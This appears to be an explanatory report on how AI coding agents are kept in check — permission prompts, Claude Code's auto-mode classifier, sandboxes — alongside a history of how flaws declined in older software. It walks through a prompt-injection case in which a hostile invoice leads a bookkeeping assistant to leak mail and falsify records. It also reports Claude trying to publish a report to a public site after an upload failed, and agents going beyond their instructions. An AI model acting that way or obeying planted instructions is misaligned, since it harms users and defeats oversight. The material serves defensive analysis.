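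*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a guard that refers five hundred actions a day to a human reviewer can be less safe than one that refers five, because the reviewer stops paying attention.

Some programmers admit that they don't read permission requests carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The true figures may be worse, since people tend to overstate how careful they are. But 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so a prompt can still work if it is rare and the danger is visible.

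### How users switch the prompts off

Many users turn off some or all of the prompts. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had, by June 2026, written a rule to let some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic says that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed a whole programming language, such as Python. Allowing a whole language is nearly as permissive as allowing every shell command, because a Python program can do almost anything that a shell command can. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

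OpenAI found similar habits among its own staff. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) write that a sizable minority allowed every command beginning with "python". One person's settings let Codex start an unrestricted copy of itself without asking.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes permission prompts as a trade-off between fatigue and security. Each "always allow" rule reduces interruptions but permits later actions that the user never considered. An agent that asks too often can therefore end up with more freedom than one that asks less, because its user adds these rules to avoid the prompts.

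Rules written in advance don't necessarily solve this. Yan had a third group choose "allow", "ask" or "never" as a rule for each of four activities: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. They then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions that the agent asked about. In total, this group blocked only 97 of 245 excessive actions, or 40%. Yan assigned some of its members after the random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison with the other groups.

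### Reviewing each action automatically

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains which actions the classifier, a language model, reviews. Actions that can't change anything, such as searching files, run without review. Edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and undo later, also skip review. The user's narrow rules still apply, but auto mode ignores rules broad enough to let arbitrary code run. The classifier reviews shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and changes to files elsewhere.

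The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The framework removes the agent's explanations so that a misguided agent's reasoning can't sway the classifier. It also removes tool output so that the classifier doesn't read instructions planted in a hostile web page. If such a page leads the agent to try to upload a file of passwords, the classifier can still see the attempted upload and that the user didn't ask for it.

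The classifier first gives only a yes-or-no answer, and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, it reviews the same material again, reasoning before it decides. A blocked agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The default rules cover more than twenty kinds of action, including mass deletion, disabling logs and running code from unfamiliar sources. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead, but auto mode blocked it. Anthropic has since added a rule that the classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to outside destinations. A user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

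Auto mode interrupts much less than manual approval. In Anthropic's early tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send out data and 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone dangerously beyond its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. For instance, a request to tidy up a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

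Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, but expects it to help people who don't. It later compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode rather than being assigned one, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make auto mode look better than it is.

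### When the request leaves the limits unsaid

An independent test in November 2026 produced much higher error rates. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 software maintenance tasks with deliberately incomplete requests. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old files from a set of experiments but doesn't say whose. The benchmark's rules allow the agent to delete only the user's own.

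| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

The classifiers did not reliably tell the two kinds of action apart, and stronger models did not fix this. In Claude Code, a stronger model wrongly approved fewer actions, but only because it refused to answer and the product treats a refusal as a block.

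In 132 of the 143 out-of-scope cases, neither the request nor anything the agent had read stated the limit that the action broke. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating the limit, the classifiers approved 8% to 26% of the out-of-scope actions, compared with 67% to 92% in a repeat without the sentence. The classifiers also blocked fewer permitted actions when the limit was stated. In 384 new runs with the limits stated, the agents proposed no out-of-scope actions.

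These rates don't apply to everyday work, because the benchmark was deliberately vague. The researchers also took their added sentences from the answer key, while a real user may not think of a limit until the agent has crossed it. The test involved no attackers. Still, the results suggest that a sentence telling the agent what it may touch can help more than a better classifier.

The results also show a drawback of hiding tool output from the classifier. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in a list the agent read earlier. In a separate comparison of nine models, with the limits stated, the models wrongly approved 60% of out-of-scope cancellations when they couldn't read such lists and 4% when they could. But an attacker can plant instructions in any tool output the classifier reads. Anthropic knowingly accepts the loss of information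 to protect against injection.

### How a sandbox confines an agent

In a sandbox, the operating system or a separate program blocks any action outside set limits, without judging whether the action is sensible.

**Files.** By default, shell commands in Claude Code's built-in sandbox can write only to the current folder and its subfolders. The limit also covers every program a command starts, so a script can't get around it by launching another program. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* says commands can read the whole computer except for certain blocked folders, so a user who wants to protect their tax returns has to block the folder that contains them.

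**A separate account or machine.** The built-in sandbox covers shell commands but not Claude Code's own file tools, its control of the screen or any MCP servers. To confine those as well, the user can run the whole agent in a separate user account or a virtual machine. A separate account on the same computer is a simple option, because the operating system can stop one account from opening another's private files. A virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, isolates the agent further and contains none of the user's documents unless someone shares them. Anthropic describes a dedicated virtual machine as the most strongly isolated of the options it compares.

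Programs in the sandbox can reach the internet only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each requested site against a list. Codex starts with network access off, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* says that file and network limits depend on each other. Without network limits, a hijacked agent could send out any file it can read, and without file limits, it could alter the system to escape the sandbox and get network access.

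Claude Code's standard proxy allows or blocks connections by site name and does not inspect encrypted traffic. If the user permits GitHub, the agent can reach everything on GitHub, including an attacker's pages. Anthropic also warns that a program may be able to disguise which site it is contacting. An organization can install a stricter proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic.

An agent can't reveal a password or token it never had. In the cloud version of Claude Code, the real GitHub token stays outside the sandbox, and the agent gets a substitute that works only with a special proxy. When the agent uploads code, the proxy checks that it is going to the permitted branch, then adds the real token and forwards the request. A hijacked agent could still misuse this access during the session, but the attacker couldn't steal the real token for later use.

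A sandbox requires less attention from the user than permission prompts but more preparation. Anthropic found that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use, because commands within the sandbox's limits could run without approval. But some common tools, including Docker, don't work inside it, and many others need the user to approve the sites they contact. When the sandbox makes a command fail, Claude may ask to run it outside, so the decision returns to a user who may be tired. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it. Organizations that depend on the sandbox can change both behaviors in the settings.

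### The invoice assistant in a sandbox

Suppose the bookkeeper's firm moves the invoice assistant to a virtual machine. The assistant can open the shared invoice folder and contact two sites, the firm's email provider and a page of exchange rates. A proxy outside the machine holds the token for her mailbox. Then the hostile invoice arrives, and the model follows the instructions in the pale paragraph.

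| What the attacker tries | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the tax returns and saved passwords on her laptop | Fails | They are not on the virtual machine |
| Send data to his own website | Fails | The site is not on the proxy's list |
| Steal the mailbox token for later use | Fails | The assistant never has it |
| Email her old correspondence to himself | Succeeds | The firm permits the email provider |
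| Change or delete invoices in the shared folder | Succeeds if the assistant can write there | The sandbox allows work in that folder |
| Put a false total in the summary | Succeeds | The sandbox doesn't check whether an answer is true |
| Save a false account number in the notes | Succeeds if the notes outlast the session | Writing notes is part of the job |

The attacker gets the old mail through a service that the firm deliberately permitted. The theft passes through the proxy as a connection to the usual provider with the usual token, just like the messages the bookkeeper wants. The sandbox protected her laptop and the firm's other systems, but not the mailbox, which was the attacker's target.

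The firm can also restrict what the assistant can do within the permitted service, much as the GitHub proxy checks where code is going. It could use a token that only allows reading mail, but the bookkeeper would then have to send queries to suppliers herself. Or it could let the assistant write only to approved recipients, as the Frontier Model Forum suggests. It could also make the invoice folder read-only, but then invoices would have to be filed and renamed by hand.

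The other two limits might catch the theft of the mail. A prompt before each outgoing message would stop it if the bookkeeper read the address. A classifier could compare her request for a summary with the tool call that forwards years of correspondence to a stranger, and the mismatch would be a strong reason to block the call. The decision would be harder if she had asked the assistant to send queries to a dozen suppliers and the attacker's message were sent along with them.

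### Willison and Anthropic on isolation and review

In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Willison (2026) argued in March that AI-based protections against prompt injection are unreliable because they don't always give the same answer. He wanted coding agents to run by default in a sandbox that restricts file access and network connections by fixed rules. He also noted that auto mode lets an agent install any software package the project already lists, and that installing a compromised one would look normal. Attackers had compromised LiteLLM, a package many AI projects use, on the morning he wrote.

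The August figures only partly persuaded Willison. He accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but noted that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He described a package whose instructions tell agents to use a data-stealing tool to download extra files before running its tests, and could not see how any version of auto mode would prevent this. No attack had succeeded against auto mode in the Trajectory Labs test, but Rehberger got past it later that month.

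Anthropic argues that a classifier should be compared with what people actually do, which is approve nearly every prompt or switch the prompts off. By that standard, a classifier that stops most dangerous commands makes these users safer, even if a perfectly attentive person would do better. Willison also values convenience, and says in *Living dangerously with Claude* that he gets "enormous value" from running agents with as few restrictions as possible, though the risks worry him deeply.

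The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because review and isolation can each catch attacks that the other misses. A sandbox can stop a disguised download tool from sending data to an unknown site even if the classifier approved the command, and a classifier can flag a message that the sandbox permits. Anthropic calls the classifier "a per-action control, not an isolation boundary" and says that isolation adds further protection when an agent runs unattended.

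OpenAI combines automatic review with a sandbox in Codex. Its reviewer, Auto-review, considers only actions that would leave the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. Manual approval would have interrupted the user for each of the other 720, but Auto-review approved 713 of them and refused 7. Codex found a safer alternative in four of the refused cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

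This arrangement still depends on where the organization sets the sandbox's limits, because Auto-review never examines what happens inside the sandbox. OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues don't expect such a system to ever offer firm guarantees.

The default settings remain in dispute. Claude Code now starts interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan, although Anthropic warns that the mode "does not guarantee safety". Users have to turn on the built-in sandbox themselves. Someone who accepts these defaults has a classifier but no sandbox, so a dangerous command that the classifier misses will run with all of that person's rights.

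## Whether flaws diminished as older software matured

Software can become safer with age in three main ways. Developers can fix bugs until few are left. They can change how they write programs so that a whole class of bugs no longer occurs. Or they can turn a risky feature off by default, so that fewer people are exposed to it. Older software has examples of all three, with very different results.

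### Finding and fixing bugs in OpenBSD

Years of fixing bugs will do little to make a program safer if it contains so many that each year's fixes barely reduce the total. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla looked at how often people reported vulnerabilities in four operating systems. For three of them, he found no convincing evidence that the rate had fallen.

In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) tested whether flaws diminished as OpenBSD matured. OpenBSD is a free operating system whose developers have long made security a priority, and they reasoned that if even it showed no improvement, less careful projects presumably wouldn't either. They collected the vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005 from the project's security page and four public databases, then searched earlier versions of the source code by hand to find when each flaw first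 appeared. This let them follow the code of the May 1998 release over time and set aside the flaws that later releases had added.

Of the 140 vulnerabilities in the study, 87 (62%) were already present in the 1998 release. The old code wasn't noticeably worse than the new code, but there was more of it. At least 61% of the lines in the last version studied had not changed since 1998. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study period to 28 in the second. According to the best-fitting statistical model, people were finding an old flaw about every 20 days at the start of the period and every 42 days at the end.

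The improvement was real but slow. Under the same model, people had found an estimated 67.6% of the old flaws after seven and a half years, which would leave about 42 undiscovered in a system known for its security.

Ozment and Schechter couldn't measure how hard people were looking for flaws. If researchers had lost interest in the old code, reports would have fallen even if the flaws were still there. Ozment and Schechter also sometimes had to count a bundle of fixes as a single vulnerability, which may have made the decline look faster than it was. On the other hand, they counted every flaw equally, so their figures don't reflect any improvement that made flaws less harmful without removing them.

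Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD data to 2020 and added nine years of data on Firefox. In both programs, the number of known flaws per line of code generally fell. But the number per line of new code varied between releases, with no clear improvement. The programs seem to have become safer because developers removed old flaws, not because they made fewer new ones. The most recent releases may also look safer than they are, because people have had less time to find their flaws.

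Flaws can remain for years even in widely used software. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) examined 5,914 vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects. The average flaw stayed in the code for about four years. The average was about two years in Chromium, the code behind Google's Chrome browser, and about seven in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

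### The quiet period after a release

Ordinary bugs are found most often just after a release and less often later, as would be expected if people find the easiest ones first. Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) found in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* that vulnerabilities often do not follow this pattern. They studied 700 releases of 38 popular programs, including operating systems, browsers and server software. For each release, they compared the time until the first publicly reported vulnerability with the time between the first and the second, counting only flaws that someone had shown to be exploitable.

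The first wait was longer in 431 releases (62%). In the median release, it was 1.54 times as long as the second. Clark and colleagues call the first wait the honeymoon, and its median length was 110 days.

They suggest that attackers need time to learn a program. Once someone finds a flaw, the same technique may reveal others, or the news may prompt more people to look. In support of this, 77% of the first flaws also affected earlier versions of the same program. Those flaws probably weren't very easy to find, since no one had found them before the new version came out. The quiet period was also relatively shorter when the first flaw was in old code, which attackers had already had time to study.

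The effect is moderate. The first wait was longer than the second for 62% of releases overall and only 49% of those from 2004. It would be longer about half the time even if familiarity made no difference and the two waits varied in the same way. The 700 results are also not independent, because releases of the same program share code. And the data cover only public reports, so they would not show a criminal quietly exploiting a flaw in the first month.

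The honeymoon is compatible with the decline in OpenBSD because the two studies cover different parts of a program's life. Ozment and Schechter followed the same code for more than seven years, while Clark and colleagues looked at the first few discoveries after each release. Reports could increase while attackers learn how a program works and decrease years later as the remaining flaws become harder to find. A short list of known flaws is therefore weak evidence that a new program is safe. A sudden rise in reports may mean only that people have started looking, not that the program is getting worse.

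### Memory safety in Android

Programs written in C and C++ can accidentally read or write outside the memory set aside for a piece of data. An attacker may be able to use such a mistake to steal data or take control of the program. Memory-safe languages, such as Java, Kotlin and Rust, prevent most of these mistakes automatically. Rust gives programmers nearly as much control over the machine as C++ does, so they can also use it for the low-level parts of an operating system.

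Around 2019, the developers of Google's Android operating system began writing more of their new code in memory-safe languages. Memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024 (Google, 2024). Over the same period, the number of these flaws fell from 223 (The Hacker News, 2025) to a projected 36. Their share dropped below 20% for the first time in 2025, according to *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025).

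Google did not achieve this by rewriting the old code. Google (2022) said explicitly that it did not aim to convert existing C and C++ to Rust. Most of Android's code was still memory-unsafe in 2024, and the flaws declined anyway because they are concentrated in new and recently changed code. As code gets older, people find and fix its flaws. Google describes the decline as exponential, so the number of flaws per line in code that is *t* years old is roughly

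*d*(*t*) = *d*(0) × e^(−*t*/*τ*),

where *d*(0) is the number per line in new code and *τ* is the average time a flaw survives. If flaws survive for an average of 2.5 years, the figure Google used in a simulation based on its own projects, five-year-old code has e² or about 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code. With the average of about four years that Alexopoulos and colleagues found, it has about 3.4 times fewer.

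Suppose that programmers add 100 memory-safety flaws to a system every year, and that others find and fix 100 a year. If all new code became memory-safe at once, people would find about 14 flaws in the fifth year after the change (100 × e⁻²), even if nobody rewrote any old code. The actual change was more gradual. In Android 13, released in 2022, Rust made up about 21% of the new code written in C, C++ or Rust.

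Google also worked on making its old code safer during these years, so the new languages may not account for all of the improvement. Memory-safety flaws in Android fell by 84% between 2019 and 2024. If Google's percentages and yearly counts cover the same set of flaws, Android's total fell from about 293 to about 150, but all other kinds together rose from about 70 to about 114. Google argues that the overall risk still fell, because memory-safety flaws tend to be more severe and attackers are more likely to exploit them.

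Rust code itself has had very few of these flaws. By November 2025, Android contained about 5 million lines of Rust. Developers had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in that code, which they fixed before release. Vander Stoep calculates a rate of 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million for Android's C and C++ code. Undiscovered flaws are unlikely to account for such a large difference, although people have had less time to search the Rust code, and one flaw is too few to give a precise ratio.

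The change also seems to have saved Google work. Rust code spent about 25% less time in review than C++ code, and developers had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Developers are tempted to skip security measures because many of them slow down the program or the work of writing it, so a safer method that also saves time is much easier to adopt.

### SQL injection

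Programmers have long been able to prevent SQL injection with parameterized queries, which keep a visitor's text separate from the database command. Yet SQL injection still causes serious harm. In 2023, the criminal group Cl0p exploited an SQL injection flaw in MOVEit Transfer, a file-transfer program, and stole data from thousands of organizations.

Parameterised queries differ from Rust's protections mainly in that programmers have to remember to use them. A Rust compiler (the program that turns source code into a working program) rejects most memory mistakes unless the programmer deliberately marks a section as unsafe, which is the case for about 4% of Android's Rust code. Most database software accepts parameterised queries but also accepts commands that a programmer has pasted together from pieces of text. The programmer has to choose the safe method every time, and one careless query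 among thousands can expose the whole database. Parameters also don't work everywhere, because they can hold a value but not the name of a column. If visitors can choose which column to sort by, for example, the program usually has to check their choice against a list.

It is hard to tell how much rarer SQL injection has become, because public databases count only reported flaws. *Vulnerability Type Distributions in CVE* (2006) warns that the researchers who report them have many different goals. A fall in reports could mean that programmers make the mistake less often, or that researchers have moved on to something else.

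Developers can make the safe method compulsory by building it into their tools. Google calls this approach Safe Coding and says it has also been very successful against cross-site scripting, in which an attacker uses a website to run code in other people's browsers. A company could use it against SQL injection by adopting a database library that accepts only queries the company's programmers wrote in advance. New code would then be safe by default, but someone would still have to find and replace the dangerous queries in old programs.

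### Office macros

A macro is a small program inside a document, such as a script that fills in a spreadsheet. Criminals have used macros to spread malware since the 1990s. Before 2022, Microsoft Office usually opened a document containing macros with a warning and a button to enable them, so criminals wrote documents that persuaded people to click the button. Organizations could block macros from the internet completely, but they had to turn on the setting themselves.

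In February 2022, Microsoft announced that Office would block macros in files from the internet by default. Windows labels these files with the Mark of the Web. If a document has this label, Office now blocks its macros and no longer offers a button to enable them. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* explains that users can still unblock a file by ticking a box in its properties. An organization can also exempt particular folders, websites or publishers.

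Ducklin points out in *Office macro security* (2022) that Microsoft took more than 20 years to make this small change to a default setting. The company released the block to most ordinary users in June 2022, withdrew it in early July after complaints, and resumed the release later that month.

Some users had good reasons to complain. Many companies shared documents through cloud services, and their macros stopped working if they had not registered those services as trusted. The workarounds were awkward. The Stack's *Microsoft backtracks on change to block Office macros, despite security concerns* (2022) quotes Vince Hardwick, a developer who had just paid for a digital certificate so that his customers could keep using his macros. Microsoft then withdrew the block without notice. Another commenter welcomed the withdrawal and predicted that small and medium-sized businesses would "implode"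 if the block went ahead unchanged. The withdrawal dismayed security experts. Kevin Beaumont, a former Microsoft security researcher, had said in February that macros accounted for about a quarter of ransomware break-ins.

Criminals largely gave up macros. The security company Proofpoint counted almost 700 campaigns with the main type of macro in 2021, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022) reports that macro use fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Most of this decline came before the block reached ordinary users, so criminals were probably preparing for it. Microsoft had also announced a separate block on an older type of Excel macro in October 2021. By early 2023, macros had almost disappeared from Proofpoint's data, and IBM recorded a 93% fall that year in emails carrying documents with the main type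 of macro.

But the criminals kept attacking by other means. Many began sending container files, such as ISO files, which hold other files. Windows put the Mark of the Web on the container but not on the document inside, so Office did not recognise that the document came from the internet. In the months when macro use declined, campaigns using containers and Windows shortcut files rose by nearly 175%. Microsoft closed the ISO loophole in November 2022. CrowdStrike's *QakBot eCrime Campaign Leverages Microsoft OneNote Attachments* describes how criminals then moved to files for OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program. One group that had relied almost entirely on macros tried as many as six methods in one month, according to CyberScoop's *Cybercriminals have adapted since Microsoft’s decision to block macros* (2023).

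In a later method called ClickFix, criminals trick people into running a harmful command on their own computers, for example by telling them that it will fix a problem, so the attack doesn't need an infected document. The Hacker News' *17,000 URLs Reveal How ClickFix Turns Trusted Websites Into Malware Traps* (2026) reports that in 2025, ClickFix accounted for 47% of the break-ins for which Microsoft's security experts identified how the attackers first got in. By June 2026, it was the leading way to deliver malware, according to Palmer's *ClickFix Now Cybercriminals' Favorite Malware Delivery Technique* (2026).

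Office documents also remain dangerous. Antipov (2026) reports in a Russian article, *Каждый четвертый вредоносный файл в корпоративных сетях — документ Word или Excel*, that a quarter of the malicious files found in corporate networks are Word or Excel documents. That doesn't mean macros have returned, since a document can also contain a dangerous link or exploit a bug in Word.

The block stopped a method that had worked for more than two decades, and it took criminals time to develop new ones. But these figures don't show whether fewer people became victims, and a 93% fall in one kind of attack is not evidence that the overall danger fell by as much.

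### Conditions for decline

Flaws declined fastest where a fix covered a whole class of them. Rust prevents most memory mistakes whatever an attacker tries, while the macro block depended on a label that some files didn't carry. Better tools for finding individual bugs have been less effective. Many developers use fuzzers, which feed software large amounts of unusual input to make it crash. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that introducing fuzzers did not significantly shorten how long memory flaws survived, though they call for more research. Google, which built many such tools, concluded that they treat the symptoms and require constant effort.

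Without a fix for the whole class of flaws, developers have to remove flaws faster than they add them. This is much easier if the code changes slowly. OpenBSD improved largely because most of its 1998 code stayed the same for years while people searched it for flaws. A program can also become safer as it grows if the new code is free of the flaw. In Google's simulation, the amount of code doubled every six years, but memory-safety flaws fell sharply.

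Who pays for insecurity also seems to matter, although the evidence is thinner. Google says it changed languages because memory-safety flaws were becoming more expensive and complicated to manage. It had to fix them itself, so it benefited directly from having fewer. Ransomware victims bore much of the cost of malicious macros, while Microsoft had to deal with complaints from customers whose documents stopped working. This may help explain why Microsoft waited so long, but the company could also have underestimated the danger or overestimated how many people read warnings.

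A fix protects only the people who receive it. The macro block took nine months to go from its first preview to the last of the main business versions of Office. It reached Microsoft Project only in August 2024, and it doesn't apply to Macs. Studies of how long flaws survive usually count only the time until developers release a fix, because researchers rarely know when users install it. Shi, Zou and colleagues note that some users wait a long time, so people can remain exposed for much longer than the published figures suggest.

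For AI agents, the question is how many of these conditions already hold, and whether developers can bring about the rest.

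## Whether agent tools are becoming safer

The hopeful view of agent security is that today's tools are dangerous mainly because they are new. It depends on four premises:

- People find and fix flaws faster than developers add new ones.
- Developers learn which access each task needs and remove the rest.
- Default settings become stricter, which protects users who never change a setting.
- Agents stay useful under the stricter limits, so users don't turn the limits off.

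If all of these are true, an agent should become safer for any given task. Total harm could still grow, because it also depends on how much people use agents and how often criminals attack them.

OpenClaw is a good test of the premises because so much of its security history is public. The programmer Peter Steinberger started it as an experiment on his own computer in Vienna, and it launched in November 2025. In Goldman's *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* (2026), Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said in February that he was glad hobbyists were trying such an agent first, because people would learn a lot before companies adopted it. But he doubted that developers could easily reconcile broad access with safety.

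OpenClaw was a hobbyist tool only briefly. In a post on its website that includes figures up to 30 April, Steinberger wrote that companies were already running the agent in production.

### Reports of flaws in OpenClaw

People found flaws in OpenClaw quickly. By mid-February, the project had 73 disclosed vulnerabilities, 15 of which AISLE, a company whose AI system searches for bugs, had found in a couple of weeks. OpenClaw received 1,309 reports between 10 January and 30 April, or about 12 a day. By 30 April, its maintainers had published 535 of them as security advisories and closed 746 as invalid.

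Steinberger writes that new reports had become much less frequent by then, and he credits the team's security work. He gives no monthly figures, and the decline may have other causes. The project had published a policy on which reports it would accept, which probably discouraged some people from sending reports it excluded. Researchers may also have already found the easiest flaws or moved on to newer products. Ozment and Schechter had the same difficulty interpreting the decline in reported OpenBSD vulnerabilities.

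The number of reports is a poor measure of risk even when it is accurate. It rises when somebody examines the code with a new tool, as AISLE did. Publishing an advisory together with a fix also raises the count, but makes everyone who installs the fix safer. OpenClaw's rules exclude most prompt injection from the count.

It also depends on who decides which reports are valid. Steinberger's examples of bad reports include complaints that the agent runs commands and that plugins execute code. These are useless as bug reports, because the software is supposed to do both. But the criminals behind the ClawHavoc campaign also relied on the normal capabilities of extensions, so a user can lose their passwords through behavior that the project correctly describes as intended.

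Reports marked critical were the least reliable. Of 109 such reports, the maintainers published 14 and closed 95 (87%). AI tools may explain some of this. *Introducing Patch the Planet*, by the security company Trail of Bits, says that models rate every bug as critical unless someone gives them guidance on severity. Researchers who report flaws also have an incentive to exaggerate them, since a published flaw in a famous project helps their careers. But Steinberger, whose team judges the reports, has an incentive to play them down.

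### The September audit

An audit avoids some of these problems because one team examines the code and confirms each finding. Trail of Bits audited OpenClaw as part of Patch the Planet, a programme in which experts use AI to find flaws in open-source software and help to repair them. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that the auditors confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, of which 2 were high, 16 medium and 6 low in severity. It adds that none was critical and that the maintainers fixed every issue that needed action. The article is an AI-generated summary of the project's own account, so its details need some caution.

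The lack of critical flaws is weak evidence of progress. Of the 535 advisories published by April, 14 (2.6%) were critical. If flaws in September had been just as likely to be critical, the audit would still have found no critical flaws among the 24 about 53% of the time, since (1 − 0.026)²⁴ ≈ 0.53.

The kinds of flaw are more informative. The software failed to carry permissions from one step of a longer request to the next. It used several internal names for the same thing, and it sometimes checked one resource and then acted on another. Long-running tasks could also keep access after the owner had withdrawn it. Suwansathit and colleagues had described very similar mistakes in the spring. By September the maintainers had repaired many individual flaws, but they evidently had not yet found a way to prevent such mistakes when building the software.

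New code has also brought new flaws. On 26 September, five days after ClawBeat's summary, OffSeq's *OpenClaw for iOS versions >= 2026.7.1 and < 2026.8.11 do not enforce saved Gateway TLS pins* (2026) listed a critical flaw in the iPhone app. The app saved pins, which are fingerprints that let it detect a different server posing as the right one, but did not enforce them in its control screen. The affected versions begin in July, so the flaw was probably not in the code that researchers searched in the spring. Version 2026.8.1, which contained the audit's fixes, is also affected.

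An audit can also miss a lot in older code. Trail of Bits quotes an unnamed maintainer of another project that had a security audit last year and then received countless AI-written reports. Patch the Planet still found nine new vulnerabilities in four days.

OpenClaw is not unusual in this. In September, researchers at AIR Security disclosed a flaw they called Plugin4Shell, which affected tools from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft (The Information, *Same Flaw Found in Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot*). *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) explains that the flaw broke version pinning for plugins. The agents requested the approved version but never verified that the files they received matched it. An attacker could then run code on the user's machine without the user clicking anything.

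Pinning is a protection that ecosystems adopt as they mature, and four of the richest companies in the industry made the same mistake in implementing it. But the mistake is a missing check, which developers can repair permanently. Plugin4Shell is therefore evidence that agent tools are not yet mature, though it doesn't show that they can't become so.

### Version 2.0

OpenClaw released version 2.0 at the end of August. According to TechSpot, the release contained more than 16,000 merged code changes, roughly half of all those in the project's history. OpenClaw's code changes too quickly for it to become safer in the way OpenBSD did, so it can become safer only if its developers make fewer mistakes in new code.

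The release does contain good evidence that the developers are learning which access a task needs. Three changes remove unneeded access while leaving the agent able to do its job. OpenClaw now masks requests for passwords and keys, so these secrets never enter the chat history or the model's context window. It can limit file access to a workspace folder. An owner's approval of an automated job also expires if the job starts to behave differently, which partly answers the Frontier Model Forum's question about how to grant permissions for recurring work.

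Some defaults also became stricter. Pogorelec (2026), in *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*, reports that the setup program now stops any network installation that would let strangers connect without logging in. On new installations, this could prevent many unprotected control interfaces like those researchers found in January. But the sandbox remains off by default, although it would limit a hijacked agent more than any other setting. It is also one of the settings most likely to stop the agent from doing what its owner wants.

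Version 2.0 also created new exposure. Several people can now work in one live session with an agent, and an administrator decides whether each of them may read, suggest, draft or take part fully. Pogorelec notes that the developers themselves say these controls are not a security boundary. A small firm could easily mistake "read-only" for a guarantee. Steinberger had earlier written that OpenClaw is built for one trusted person per agent, and the new feature makes sharing an agent much easier without changing that design.

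In a smaller trade-off, the browser app now starts faster partly because it keeps an unencrypted copy of recent conversation in the browser's files. Someone else using a shared computer might be able to read it.

The premise that agents stay useful has mixed support. Steinberger says that some of the security work took features away from regular users. The team tightened the lists of permitted commands and accepted that some things that had been fine on single-user machines would stop working. Most of the changes protect against threats that arise when several people use one agent, which he says most users never encounter. Many people therefore lost features and gained little protection, like the companies whose harmless macros Microsoft blocked.

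TechSpot reported that users complained through July, but mostly that OpenClaw was unstable and sometimes failed to start after an update. By then, many had switched to rivals such as ChatGPT Work and Claude Cowork, which copied its approach. TechSpot does not attribute the switch to the security changes. OpenClaw's settings therefore now affect the security of a smaller share of agent users. Claude Code's defaults matter more, and they have changed to interrupt users less often.

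The team also moved many functions out of OpenClaw's core and into optional plugins. This directly reduces the attack surface, since a bug in a plugin can't hurt someone who never installed it. The security researcher Halvar Flake calls such reduction "the one thing that reliably works" in Constantin (2026), *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code*. Owners who need all the old functions benefit less, because they have to install the plugins to get them back.

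### Bug finding with AI

AI tools could change how quickly flaws decline, because they make finding bugs much less work. In the first week of Patch the Planet, Trail of Bits and OpenAI's models examined 19 open-source projects and found hundreds of bugs. One model, asked to look for remotely exploitable bugs in a heavily reviewed C library, built a complete set of fuzzing tools in under a day. Trail of Bits estimates that this would have taken one of its experts two to three weeks.

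Constantin reports a similar effort by Anthropic, in which Claude flagged 493 issues in 25 open-source projects. Most of the projects are ordinary programs, but agents run on such software and call it constantly, so its flaws are part of the agents' attack surface.

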